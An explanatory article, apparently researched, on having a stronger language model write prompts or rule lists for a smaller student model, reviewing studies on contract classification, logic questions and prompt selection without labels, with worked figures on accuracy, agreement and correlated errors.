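# Using a larger language model to write prompts for a smaller one in structured decision tasks

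## What it means for one model to write another's prompt

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model to get an answer. It usually contains an instruction and the case at hand, such as a question or a customer's letter, and sometimes a few sample answers. The same model can do a task badly under one instruction and well under another, and nobody can reliably predict which wording will work without trying it. People used to do all of this testing by hand. Since about 2022, they have also used a stronger model to read a description of the task and write a longer, more explicit prompt, which a weaker model then follows to do the task.

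Researchers often call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. These names overstate what happens, because the prompt does not change the student's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces from its input. Without the prompt, the student behaves as it did before.

### Why anyone uses the weaker model

The strongest models mostly run on their makers' servers, where customers send in text and pay by the amount. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Open weight is less open than open source, since almost all makers of such models keep the training data private, according to a 2026 article on local models from the technology publisher O'Reilly. More than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *balancing innovation transparency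 and risk in open weight models*. A UK government institute put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The models that fit on an ordinary office machine are much smaller than those leaders, though, and small models are the usual students.

Cost is the easiest reason to quantify. According to O'Reilly, a developer who works with coding agents can spend $500 to $1,000 a month or more on a hosted model, while electricity for a consumer graphics card costs $20 to $40. A bank or hospital may also be legally required to keep its records on its own premises, which rules out a hosted model. A local model starts answering immediately because there is no queue or network delay, but a hosted one usually produces text faster after that, and a desktop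 machine can handle only a few requests at a time.

Many jobs also don't need the strongest model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues this about AI agents, programs that carry out a task through many separate model calls, most of them fairly simple. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgment.

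A teacher's prompt may give a small model some of the strong model's help without the cost of running the strong model on every case. A firm can have a strong hosted model write the instructions once, from a description that contains no private records, and then run ten thousand private cases through a small model on its own premises. The experiments are meant to measure whether the small model then decides nearly as well as the strong one would have.

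### One decision, two prompts

A structured decision task requires applying stated criteria to a case to choose an answer from a fixed set or assign a score on a fixed scale. Deciding whether to approve a loan and sorting contract clauses by type both qualify, but writing a poem does not.

Here is an invented example. A software company wants a small local model to read support tickets and pick out the ones that a senior engineer should see. Someone writes the obvious prompt:

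> Read this support ticket. Should we escalate it? Answer yes or no.

A stronger model, with a few sentences about the company to go on, might turn that into this:

> Decide whether to escalate this support ticket to a senior engineer. Answer yes or no for each of these four factors.
>
> 1. Data: does the ticket mention lost, damaged or exposed data?
> 2. Impact: has the customer lost a function they need for daily work?
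> 3. Repeat: has the customer reported the same fault before?
> 4. No workaround: is the customer without any other way to get the job done?
>
> Escalate if factor 1 is yes, or if at least two of factors 2, 3 and 4 are yes. Otherwise do not escalate.
>
> Example output: Data: no. Impact: yes. Repeat: yes. No workaround: no. Decision: escalate.

The four numbered items are decision factors, the considerations on which the decision should depend. Together with the rule for combining them, they form a rubric. The last line is an example output, also called a demonstration. The one-line prompt is zero-shot, meaning it has no example outputs.

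Suppose a customer writes, "No rush, but since the update I can see another company's invoices in my account." Under the one-line prompt, the student may go by the polite tone and answer no. The first factor directs it to the exposed invoices, and the rule makes them decisive, so the list improves the answer. The list could just as easily make an answer worse. It doesn't cover a customer whose contract promises a reply within four hours, so a student that follows it faithfully will miss those tickets every time.

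The rule sets how many factors are enough to escalate a ticket, and two readers can disagree about that even if they agree on all four factors. Changing "at least two" to "at least one" would make the company escalate more tickets, but the student wouldn't read any of them better. Something similar happened in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), where small models had to send each request to the right handler and reject requests outside their scope. Better prompts most improved the models that had been rejecting too many requests. In one case the correction went too far, raising accuracy on legitimate requests to 93.78% but lowering accuracy on requests the model should have rejected to 56.40%. Likewise, if the ticket prompt called for an urgency score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, a new rubric could add two points to every ticket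 without changing their order.

The example output mostly serves to set the format. A program that looks for the word after "Decision:" will fail if the student replies with a conversational paragraph, and one sample line makes that much less likely. The sample may also bias the student toward "escalate", since the only sample ends in that word and a small model may copy it.

Finally, the factor lines change the student's written reasoning. They give the company four small judgements to check against the ticket. But the student can write four sensible lines and then give the wrong verdict, or write wrong lines and still reach the right verdict, so better-looking reasons alone are not evidence of better decisions.

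To find out which of these things a new prompt has changed, the company can compare the student's answers with labels or with the teacher's answers. A label is the known correct answer or real outcome from a source outside the models, in this case whether a senior engineer did have to step in. Agreement is how often the student's answer matches the teacher's. It is weaker evidence because both models can be wrong about the same ticket. Either comparison should use held-out cases, meaning tickets that weren't used to write the prompt.

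### Three ways of working

The simplest way is to ask the teacher for a prompt once. OpenAI's developer site has a button that turns a task description into a full prompt, and the company has published the meta-prompt (a prompt for writing prompts) behind it. Under its instructions, the new prompt must specify an output format, include one to three examples where they would help, and put reasoning before any conclusion, with the classification or result always last. The ticket prompt above follows that pattern. But the teacher never sees the student's answers in a single rewrite, so it won't notice if a plausible list of factors makes the student worse.

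The alternative is to test a prompt and revise it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop. The experimenters ran a plain prompt on labelled training cases, then gave the wrong answers and the current prompt to a model, which analysed the failures and wrote revised versions. They scored these versions on separate validation cases and kept the best, repeating the process for up to three rounds. This took 100 to 300 labelled examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing between prompts. A teacher can also read labelled cases at the start and extract rules from them. Software that proposes prompts, tests them and keeps the best by itself is called a prompt optimiser. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compares six of them on chess puzzles.

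*PROPEL* (Mayilvaghanan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) tested whether the reviser has to be stronger than the student, using students of 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 first rewrote the starting prompts to follow 50 principles of prompt writing, and ten sample cases per task showed which principles each student could follow. The prompts then went through rounds of judging and revision. With GPT-4 as judge and reviser, the quality score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one summarising task rose by 22.67 points out of 100. When the Llama model judged and revised its own prompts, its score fell by 14 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama gained almost as much when it judged and revised its own prompts (21.35 points) as when GPT-4 did (23.68 points). The tasks were summaries, extraction and chat, and another OpenAI model gave most of the marks, so the results are better evidence about which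 model should revise prompts than about decisions.

The teacher can also rewrite the prompt for each question while the student is answering it. In *ProRefine*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2025; short conference version 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher for students of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The student writes ten tokens (word fragments), the teacher criticises them and rewrites the prompt, and the student starts again with room for ten more, for up to 25 rounds. In the standard set-up, the teacher first checks the student's ordinary answer and steps in only if it looks wrong. The headline gain is 3 to 37 percentage points over a plain step-by-step prompt, but the 37 comes from the 3-billion model sorting words alphabetically, without the initial check. On school maths problems, with the check, the smallest student went from 45.0% to 65.4% and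 the largest from 81.9% to 88.5%. The check mattered more on algebra problems, where the 3-billion model slipped from 56.3% to 55.1% with it and fell to 34.3% without it. Three of the five tests were mathematics and the other two were counting objects and sorting words, so none involved weighing criteria about a case. The method helped least on the algebra set, which is multiple-choice and therefore the nearest in form to a structured decision.

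A teacher that reads the question before it writes the prompt can put the answer in the prompt. In one of Pandita and colleagues' examples, the student had to sort nine words, and the first rewritten prompt contained the whole sorted list as a sample answer, with two words in the wrong order. Part of any gain from such a prompt is the teacher's work. The teacher also has to see every case, so a bank that runs the student locally to keep its records in the building would need to run the teacher locally too.

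### The early work, 2022 to 2024

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, searched for the instruction p that maximises the average of a score f(p, Q, A) over questions Q with known answers A. They showed a model five question-and-answer pairs, had it guess the instruction behind them some 50 times, tested every guess and kept the best. On all 24 language tasks in their main test, the best guess matched or beat an instruction written by a human. Larger models wrote better guesses on average, though small ones produced some good ones given enough tries. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (September 2023) also showed the writer earlier instructions and their scores at each step. In *Instances Need More Care* (October 2023), Srivastava, Huang and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrite prompts for the stronger GPT-4, question by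 question. GPT-3.5 did better as the rewriter than GPT-4 itself on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, mathematics. One possible reason is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, which fits the finding that the advantage disappeared when GPT-3.5 could not see GPT-4's current answer. GPT-3.5 also had help from 16 sample rewrites in the meta-prompt, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4. When a still weaker model, Mistral 7B, rewrote prompts for GPT-3.5, it turned yes/no questions into true/false ones in 19 of 250 cases. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in all 19, but the automatic marking counted every one as an error.

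By 2024 the practice was common enough for OpenAI to publish a how-to guide. The guide defined meta-prompting as typically using "a higher intelligence model that optimizes prompts for a model with less intelligence", and used the reasoning model o1-preview to improve a prompt for GPT-4o. The starting prompt was "Summarize this news article", and the new one had headings for the type of news, a summary, tags and sentiment. On 100 BBC articles from August 2024, the new prompt scored higher for categorisation, tags, sentiment and completeness, while the old one had already done well on clarity. In the guide's code, the smaller GPT-4o mini writes the summaries and GPT-4o marks them. However, the marking criteria are nearly the same as the new prompt's headings, so a summary written without any request for tags will naturally lose marks for tags. The exercise is good evidence that a smaller model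 will produce the sections a prompt requires, but because the task was summarising, it has little bearing on whether the smaller model judges better.

### How this differs from fine-tuning

The older way to move ability from a strong model to a weak one is to train the weak one. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it is called distillation when those examples are a teacher's outputs. According to *Artifact Distillation* (2026), the student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, its finished outputs, its internal representations or its written reasons. *K2P* (2026) distinguishes training a student's parameters from giving it reusable instructions. The student's answer to a case x depends on its weights θ, which fine-tuning changes, and on its prompt p, which a teacher can write. In *TED* (2026), for example, the teacher compares the student's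 attempts with its own and with the correct answer, then passes on only a list of tips and common mistakes, which goes in the prompt between the standing instruction and the question.

Prompting keeps the original model intact, is easy to deploy, and often works without access to the model's gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights), as *p1* (2026) notes. A person can also read the prompt. A support manager who thinks factor 3 is a mistake can delete it from the ticket prompt in a few seconds, and there is no comparable way to edit a model's weights.

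But the student has to process the whole prompt again for every case, and a router that handles every incoming request has little time for a long one. Small models may also cope badly with length. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) reports that long, instruction-heavy prompts with many examples, adapted from large-model practice, worked for frontier models but made Phi Silica, a Microsoft model with 3.3 billion parameters, significantly worse. The developers fine-tuned it instead and used a minimal prompt. Small teams can now fine-tune models too. According to O'Reilly, a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters will train on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Phi Silica's task was rewording short texts, not making decisions, but the warning applies to any small student, because a strong model asked only for a better prompt may well write a long one full of examples.

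## Contract clauses and logic questions: rules written from labelled cases

A long prompt doesn't always hurt a small model. In *Prompt-Level Distillation*, Badhe and Shah (2026) gave Gemma-3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters, a list of rules about 4,600 tokens long, and its score on a set of contract questions rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher model that wrote the rules, scored only 0.77 on the same questions with a plain instruction. The student's higher score is less surprising given that the teacher had the correct answers to 7,191 practice cases when it wrote the rules, while neither model had any when it worked from the plain instruction.

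### How the teacher writes the rules

The contract questions come from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a public dataset of 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which one party promises to keep another's information secret. Each agreement is paired with the same 17 statements, such as that the receiving party may keep some of the information even after the contract's return or destruction clause takes effect. Each pair is labelled Entailment if the contract supports the statement, Contradiction if it conflicts with it, and NotMentioned if it does neither. The 423 training contracts yield 7,191 labelled cases, the 61 validation contracts 1,037 and the 123 test contracts 2,091.

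The teacher receives one labelled training case at a time. It explains why the label is right, then turns the explanation into a general rule that leaves out names but keeps the reason for the answer. According to the meta-prompt, the rule will go to a very small model, so it must be a yes-or-no check that stands on its own, such as "Check if word X is present" rather than "Think about the context".

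This produces thousands of small rules, many of them near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for rules with similar meanings, and the clustering algorithm DBSCAN looks for crowded regions among these lists. With Badhe and Shah's settings, a cluster forms where a rule has at least six rules, counting itself, within a cosine distance of 0.4. (Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is zero when they point the same way.) The program discards rules outside any cluster. The number of clusters isn't set in advance, but the contract rules fell into 17, the same as the number of statements in the dataset, so the algorithm probably did little more than sort the rules by statement. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers picked as the more capable model for this step, then merged each cluster into one instruction.

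Next, the student answers the training cases with the merged rules in its prompt. Gemini 3 Pro gets a sample of the student's failures and some of its successes, looks for what went wrong and rewrites the rules. Without the successes, a correction for one contract can break the answers for ten others. The cycle repeats until errors on the validation cases stop falling, which took two rounds for the contracts. The final rules then go into the student's system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each case. The student answers without writing out its reasoning, which keeps it fast.

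*Concept Distillation from Strong to Weak Models via Hypotheses-to-Theories Prompting* (2024) describes an earlier method with some of the same parts. A strong model looked at each labelled case that a weak model had got wrong, proposed a concept that would have helped, and added it to the weak model's prompt after checking it. Badhe and Shah instead start from every labelled case and use the student's mistakes only for revision.

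### A rule about keeping copies

One finished rule covers whether the receiving party may keep copies for its archives. In paraphrase:

- Entailment, if the contract explicitly allows the party to keep copies for a purpose such as legal records, backup or compliance.
- Contradiction, if the contract orders the return or destruction of all the information and makes no exception for such purposes.
- NotMentioned, if the contract is silent about return and destruction, or doesn't make clear whether the party may keep copies.

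Before revision, the rule had no condition for NotMentioned and relied on a short list of exception phrases, such as "subject to" and "except for". The revision added that condition, more verbs that mean "keep", and a note that an order to destroy whatever the party can't return counts as getting rid of the information.

Exceptions need this much attention because models handle them poorly. Contracts often forbid something and then allow it in certain cases, sometimes pages later. Koreeda and Manning tested their own fine-tuned model on this, using only cases where the correct answer was the less common one for that statement. The model got 77% right when there was no exception and 40% when there was one in the same passage. When the exception was elsewhere in the contract, it got none right, although there were few such cases.

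The rule on reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) changed more. The first version searched for terms like "decompile" and gave Entailment if they appeared and NotMentioned if they didn't. It would have treated a contract that expressly permitted reverse engineering as one that banned it. The revised rule checks whether the contract prohibits or permits reverse engineering, and gives Contradiction if it permits it.

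### Two rules that contradicted each other

Because the teacher sees one contract at a time, it can draw opposite conclusions from similar contracts. From one training case it concluded that a requirement to return "all" information, with no exceptions listed, contradicts the claim that the party may keep some. From another it concluded that the same requirement leaves that claim NotMentioned. Badhe and Shah attribute these contradictions to the teacher missing some nuance in a single example. The labels may also cause some of them. For the training contracts, crowd workers picked out the relevant passages and one researcher judged the label from those passages alone, whereas for most of the test contracts the researcher read the whole document.

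Merging alone would resolve conflicts between rules more or less at random, and the merging model tends to drop rules that serve rare labels. The revision loop tests the merged rules against the labels. Suppose the NotMentioned version survives the merge. The student then answers NotMentioned for every contract that orders the return of everything, and many of those answers don't match the labels. The teacher receives these errors alongside the correct answers and revises the rule so that an order to return everything without exceptions is a Contradiction, and NotMentioned is for contracts that leave the matter open. The loop therefore selects the reading that fits more of the labels, without working out what the clause would mean in court.

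### The results

Badhe and Shah tested three students: Gemma; Mistral Small 3.1, a larger open-weight model with 24 billion parameters; and Gemini 2 Flash, an older and cheaper hosted model. They compared the rules with a zero-shot prompt, with five randomly chosen example outputs, and with TextGrad, a prompt optimiser that uses a model to criticise a prompt in words and revise it. They also fine-tuned the two open-weight students on the teacher's written reasoning.

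The two tasks besides the contracts were sorting StereoSet sentences into four topics (842 for training, 211 for validation and 1,053 for testing) and answering multiple-choice logic questions from LogiQA (7,376, 651 and 651). The LogiQA figures are accuracy, and the others are macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label such as Contradiction counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the student's uses of that label that were right and R is the share of the cases with that label that the student found.

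| Prompt or training | Gemma, contracts | Mistral, contracts | Gemma, StereoSet | Mistral, StereoSet | Gemma, LogiQA | Mistral, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Five random examples | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| TextGrad | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
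| Rules before revision | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Rules after revision | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Gemini 2 Flash went from 0.73 to 0.83 on the contracts, from 0.53 to 0.93 on StereoSet and from 0.64 to 0.67 on LogiQA.

The method did best on the contracts, particularly with Gemma, whose rules beat fine-tuning by seven points. Mistral's rules beat it by only one point, and did worse than fine-tuning before they were revised. The revision loop added two or three points on the contracts for every model and almost nothing on the other tasks. Fine-tuning on the labels themselves might also have been harder to beat than fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning. Koreeda and Manning trained a smaller model that way in 2021 and reached 88.5% accuracy. That isn't comparable with a macro-F1 of 0.83, because mistakes on rare labels lower accuracy less, but the result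 suggests that a company with thousands of labels should also try ordinary training.

The jump on StereoSet is the largest and probably the least interesting. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) introduced the dataset to measure how strongly language models prefer stereotyped sentences about gender, profession, race and religion. Here the student only has to read a sentence with a blank in it and name which of the four topics it belongs to. The learned prompt is a few lines long. The student finds the noun next to the blank and labels a job title as profession, a family word as gender, a country or nationality as race, and a religious group or caste as religion. Many people would not call a nationality a race, and a plain instruction doesn't specify that this dataset does. Five random examples raised Gemini 2 Flash from 0.53 to 0.83, so the students mostly needed to learn how the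 dataset defines its categories. The full set of nearly 17,000 items also has only 321 target terms (such as "Arab" or "software developer"), so the test sentences very likely repeat many terms that the teacher had already seen.

### Why the student beat the unaided teacher

Something similar explains much of the gain on contracts. If a contract protects information "in whatever form" without mentioning speech, a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers what someone says in a meeting. The teacher produced one rule answering Entailment and another answering NotMentioned. The people who labelled the dataset had to settle on a convention, and they worked from a guideline with examples for each of the 17 statements. A model without labels has to guess that convention, but rules drawn from thousands of labels mostly remove the need to guess.

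The finished rules also helped the teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, whose score rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with them in its prompt. Gemma trailed it by ten points when both had plain instructions and by three when both had the rules. Gemma scored higher only when it had the rules and the teacher did not.

The fixed set of 17 statements also helps. Koreeda and Manning tried replacing the text of each statement with a meaningless symbol, so that their model had to learn what each symbol stood for from the training cases alone. Accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. Always giving the most common answer for each statement, without reading the contract, was right 67.4% of the time. When the questions are fixed, a model can do well by learning one rule per question, and the prompt that the teacher wrote is roughly 17 such rules in English. It would not help with an eighteenth question, and there is no reason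 to expect it to work on leases or employment contracts, which the dataset leaves out.

The number of labels mattered too. Badhe and Shah rebuilt the prompt for Gemini 2 Flash from growing portions of the training set. With 1,030 labelled cases, about as many as 60 contracts supply, the student scored 0.77, four points above its zero-shot score. It scored 0.80 with 3,090 cases and 0.83 with 6,178, and the last thousand cases added nothing. The testing loops in the previous section used 100 to 300 labelled cases, and an office with that many contract labels should expect a gain closer to four points than ten, if any.

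### Why the logic questions barely moved

LogiQA has slightly more labelled training cases than the contracts, but they helped very little. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 questions from China's civil service examination, translated into English. Each has a short passage and four possible answers. In one, a football coach has six players and must follow rules such as "if W is on the field, X must be too". The candidate has to choose the line-up that is allowed when U and Z are both playing. Three postgraduates averaged 86% on a sample of 500 questions.

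The next question might be about dormitories and textile workers, with new constraints, so a rule about W and X would not help. The teacher can write general advice, such as testing every option against every constraint, but the student still has to do the testing, and this method has it answer without writing out any steps. Badhe and Shah give this as a limit of their approach. When a task needs fresh computation for each case, as in hard arithmetic or symbolic proofs, the teacher cannot do the reasoning in advance and store it in a summary.

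The paper's results support this better than its abstract, which counts Gemma's rise to 70% among the successes. A three-point gain on 651 test questions is about 20 questions, and chance could account for a good part of that. Mistral scored 0.56 before and after. The teacher improved from 0.80 to 0.84 with the rules, but it also reached 0.84 with TextGrad. Fine-tuning didn't help either open-weight student, so the problem isn't limited to prompts. The general claim that small models can match frontier ones with this method holds for the contracts if the frontier model doesn't get the rules, and roughly holds for StereoSet. On LogiQA, Gemma with the rules was still ten points behind the teacher with a plain instruction. The method may even hurt very small students. In *K2P*, it lowered the scores of a model with 0.8 billion parameters on three of four tasks.

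### How long the list gets

The other limit that Badhe and Shah acknowledge is length. A more complicated task needs more rules, and the list could eventually slow the student down or outgrow its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On the contracts, the prompt stayed at around 4,400 to 4,700 tokens as the training set grew from 2,060 cases to 7,190, because new cases mostly refined existing rules. But the task had only 17 fixed questions, which is why the length held steady. A bank with 200 questions about each loan file would probably need a far longer list. Even with 17 questions, the rules are about twice as long as the average contract, which is about 2,250 tokens.

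More detailed prompts did not give better answers either. With stricter clustering, which merged only very similar rules, Gemini 2 Flash got a prompt with 27 clusters and 6,449 tokens and scored 79%. With looser clustering, it got 14 clusters and 4,068 tokens and scored 80%. The setting the researchers kept scored 83%. They think the student struggled with many overly specific rules in the first case, and that the rules were too generic for unusual contracts in the second. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier warning about long prompts and small models.

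A few thousand extra tokens per case are affordable as long as the student model is cheap. Badhe and Shah report that Gemma is 25 times cheaper and 80 times faster than Gemini 3 Flash.

### Whether people can check the rules

Badhe and Shah say that the list allows "full human verification of logic" because people can read the rules, and they think this makes the method ideal for law, finance and content moderation.

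A list of 4,600 tokens is perhaps 3,500 words, which a lawyer could read in twenty minutes, and reading it can reveal inconsistencies. For example, the paper prints two finished versions of the rule about archival copies, and they disagree about contracts that require a return only on request. One gives NotMentioned unless the contract also has strong wording such as "shall not retain", while the other gives Contradiction. A lawyer who noticed this could decide which reading the firm wants and delete the other. If the same inconsistency were in a model's weights, the firm would find it only if it happened to come across the right pair of contracts.

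But the same paper warns that the teacher may pick up biases from the training data, or invent some, while it writes the rules, and that the student "will follow these instructions faithfully". This is a real danger because the teacher has to justify whatever label it receives. If a lender's past decisions were unfair to people from certain neighbourhoods, the teacher might well justify them with a sensible-sounding rule about postcodes. Clustering would not catch it. The program discards the stray rule that a single odd label produces, but a prejudice that runs through hundreds of decisions produces hundreds of similar rules, which form a cluster like any other. A reviewer would then have to recognise the problem in a rule that mentions only location.

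The warning also assumes that the student follows the rules. If it does, reading them is a strong safeguard, because the reviewer sees what will drive the decisions. But high scores can't establish that it does. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) studies models that label texts using a codebook, a list of labels with a written definition for each. A model may rely on the definition, on what it already associates with the label's name, or on the examples in the prompt, and when all three lead to the same answer, a good score can't show which one it used. The test is to reassign the definitions so that following them gives a different answer from following the names. A firm could test a contract rule the same way, by swapping two of its labels and checking whether the student's answers swap too.

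The yes-or-no form of the rules should help the student follow them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined whether an agent in a randomised trial followed its system prompt. The agent kept to a limit of one or two sentences in 72% of its replies. But it validated users in 51.7% of its turns, although the prompt discouraged automatic validation, and it asked the "gently challenging" questions the prompt called for in only 1.2%. It followed only rules whose results someone could grade. The checks that Gemini 3 Flash had to write are much more like the length limit than the advice about tone, though a phrase like "explicitly permits" still leaves the student some judgement.

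A student can also follow every rule on the list and still let something else affect the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but don't appear in their written reasoning. In a hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement. With the contract rules, a reviewer has even less evidence, because the student gives a label and no reasons. To find out whether something not on the list is affecting the answers, the reviewer has to change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as a company's name, and run the case again.

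## Reasoning questions without an answer key: the teacher's answers as the only guide

The contract rules came from 7,191 cases that people had already labelled. Many offices have the questions but not the answers, and getting the answers can mean paying an expert to search documents or check sums. In *K2P* (Knowledge-to-Prompt), by four statisticians at the University of Georgia, the teacher answers the questions instead, and the program treats those answers as the answer key.

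When the teacher gets a question wrong, a student that makes the same mistake gains a point and a student that answers correctly loses one. The researchers worked out when this matters and tested the method on four kinds of reasoning question. Unlike the student in the contract study, theirs writes out its working before it answers, so a prompt can give it a procedure to carry out on each new question.

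### How the prompt gets written

The method splits 240 unlabelled questions from one task into three sets of 80. Source questions provide material for writing prompts, search questions are used to test and revise them, and reserved questions are used to choose the final prompt. The teacher solves all 240, and the program saves its worked solutions.

To write a prompt, the teacher reads three source questions with its own solutions and turns them into a general procedure of 35 to 180 words. The procedure must leave out names, numbers and conclusions specific to those three questions, and must end with a checking step. The program rejects any procedure that is incomplete, too long or a duplicate, and the teacher keeps writing until eight have passed.

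The student then answers the 80 search questions under each of the eight prompts, and the program measures how often its answers match the teacher's. An answer that is incomplete or that the program can't read counts as a mismatch. The prompt with the highest agreement becomes the starting point for four rounds of revision.

In each round, the teacher gets the current prompt and up to three search questions, starting with those on which the two models disagreed. For each question, it sees the student's full response next to its own solution, with a warning that either may be wrong. The teacher then writes a new prompt, and the student tries it on all 80 search questions. The new prompt replaces the current one only if the two models agree on more questions. The program saves every new prompt, so the archive ends up with at most twelve.

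Finally, the student runs every archived prompt on the reserved questions, and the program picks the one whose answers match the teacher's most often. The search questions are a poor basis for this choice because the program has already used them many times to decide which prompt to keep, and a prompt can win by happening to suit those 80. In 22 of 24 runs, the last surviving prompt agreed with the teacher more often on the search questions than on the test questions.

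The researchers give an extreme example. Suppose 90% of real questions are type A and 10% are type B, but by bad luck only 40% of the search questions are type A. A prompt that handles only type A would get 90% of real questions right. A revision that handles only type B would get just 10% right, but it replaces the first prompt because it scores 60% on the search questions instead of 40%. The archive still holds the old prompt, so it can be selected again using the reserved questions.

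### The generation gap and the selection gap

A disappointing final prompt has two possible causes. Either the teacher never wrote a good one, or it did and the program passed it over. Let J* be the best accuracy that any allowed prompt could get from this student, which may be well below 100%. The shortfall then splits exactly in two:

J* − J(chosen) = [J* − J(best in archive)] + [J(best in archive) − J(chosen)]

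The researchers call the left bracketed term the generation gap and the right one the selection gap. If the best possible prompt would score 90%, the best in the archive scores 85% and the chosen one scores 83%, then the generation gap is five points and the selection gap is two.

More reserved questions can shrink the selection gap, but they can't add a better prompt to the archive. Nobody can measure the generation gap directly, because nobody knows what the best possible prompt would score, but another method can show that the gap exists by finding a better prompt. For the smaller student on questions about tables, the program picked the best archived prompt in every run, and those prompts averaged 68.7%. GEPA, a prompt optimiser that had the correct answers, averaged 71.8% with the same student, so the generation gap was about three points or more.

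### Why a teacher that makes mistakes can still rank prompts

Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose the teacher is wrong at random on a share e of them. The student is right on a share a. The two models agree when both are right, which happens on (1 − e) × a of the questions, and when both are wrong, which happens on e × (1 − a). Adding these gives

agreement = e + (1 − 2e) × a

With e = 0.1, a prompt that gives 70% accuracy gets 66% agreement, and a prompt that gives 80% accuracy gets 74%. Both agreement figures understate accuracy, but they rank the prompts correctly, which is enough for the program to pick the better one. The ranking is correct for any e below one half, even when the student is better than its teacher. With e = 0.1, a perfect student would get 90% agreement, more than any imperfect one.

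Random mistakes shrink the differences. The ten-point lead became eight points, or about six questions out of 80. With e = 0.3 it would be four points, about three questions, and a lucky guess or two could reverse it. A less accurate teacher therefore requires more reserved questions.

### Errors that teacher and student share

The formula assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent of the student's. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the teacher gets ten wrong. Under prompt A, the student gets 80 right, including all ten that the teacher missed. Under prompt B, it gets 75 right, and its 25 mistakes include the teacher's ten. The student agrees with the teacher on 70 questions under prompt A and 85 under prompt B, so the program picks B, the worse prompt. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate of agreement more precise, but the program would still pick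 B.

The researchers proved a limit on this damage. The teacher's mistakes can distort the comparison between two prompts only on questions where the teacher is wrong and the two prompts lead the student to different answers. If those questions are a share s of the total, the gap between the prompts in agreement can differ from their gap in accuracy by at most 2s. The factor of two is there because one wrong teacher answer can take a point from the better prompt and give one to the worse prompt. In the example, s is 10% and the distortion reaches the full 20 points, since prompt A is five points ahead in accuracy and 15 behind in agreement.

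Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for others, weaker models scored too high. K2P also grades one model against another's answers, although it can tolerate inflated scores if the inflation is equal for every prompt.

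A panel of teachers may be no safer than a single teacher. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Choosing a teacher and a student from different makers also helps less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both do so is

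p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For error rates of 10% and 5%, this gives 0.5% if the errors are independent and about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3. In tests on 15 open-weight models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that rate rose slightly. Both measurements came from the models' internal activations, so the figures for written answers may differ. The two models' error rates mattered as much as the correlation, which suggests choosing the more accurate teacher over the more unusual one.

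Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels, in which both models are given a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. For written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared false acceptances. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because it can't distinguish that pattern from correct answers. An office could run this check on a yes-or-no task before it trusts a teacher's answers, as long as it treats the result as a minimum estimate of shared errors.

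Another option is to ask the teacher each question many times and drop the questions on which its answers vary. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's self-consistency only weakly predicted whether it was right. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers were the same. This filtering would remove some wrong answers from the answer key but leave the consistent mistakes, which are the ones other models are likely to repeat.

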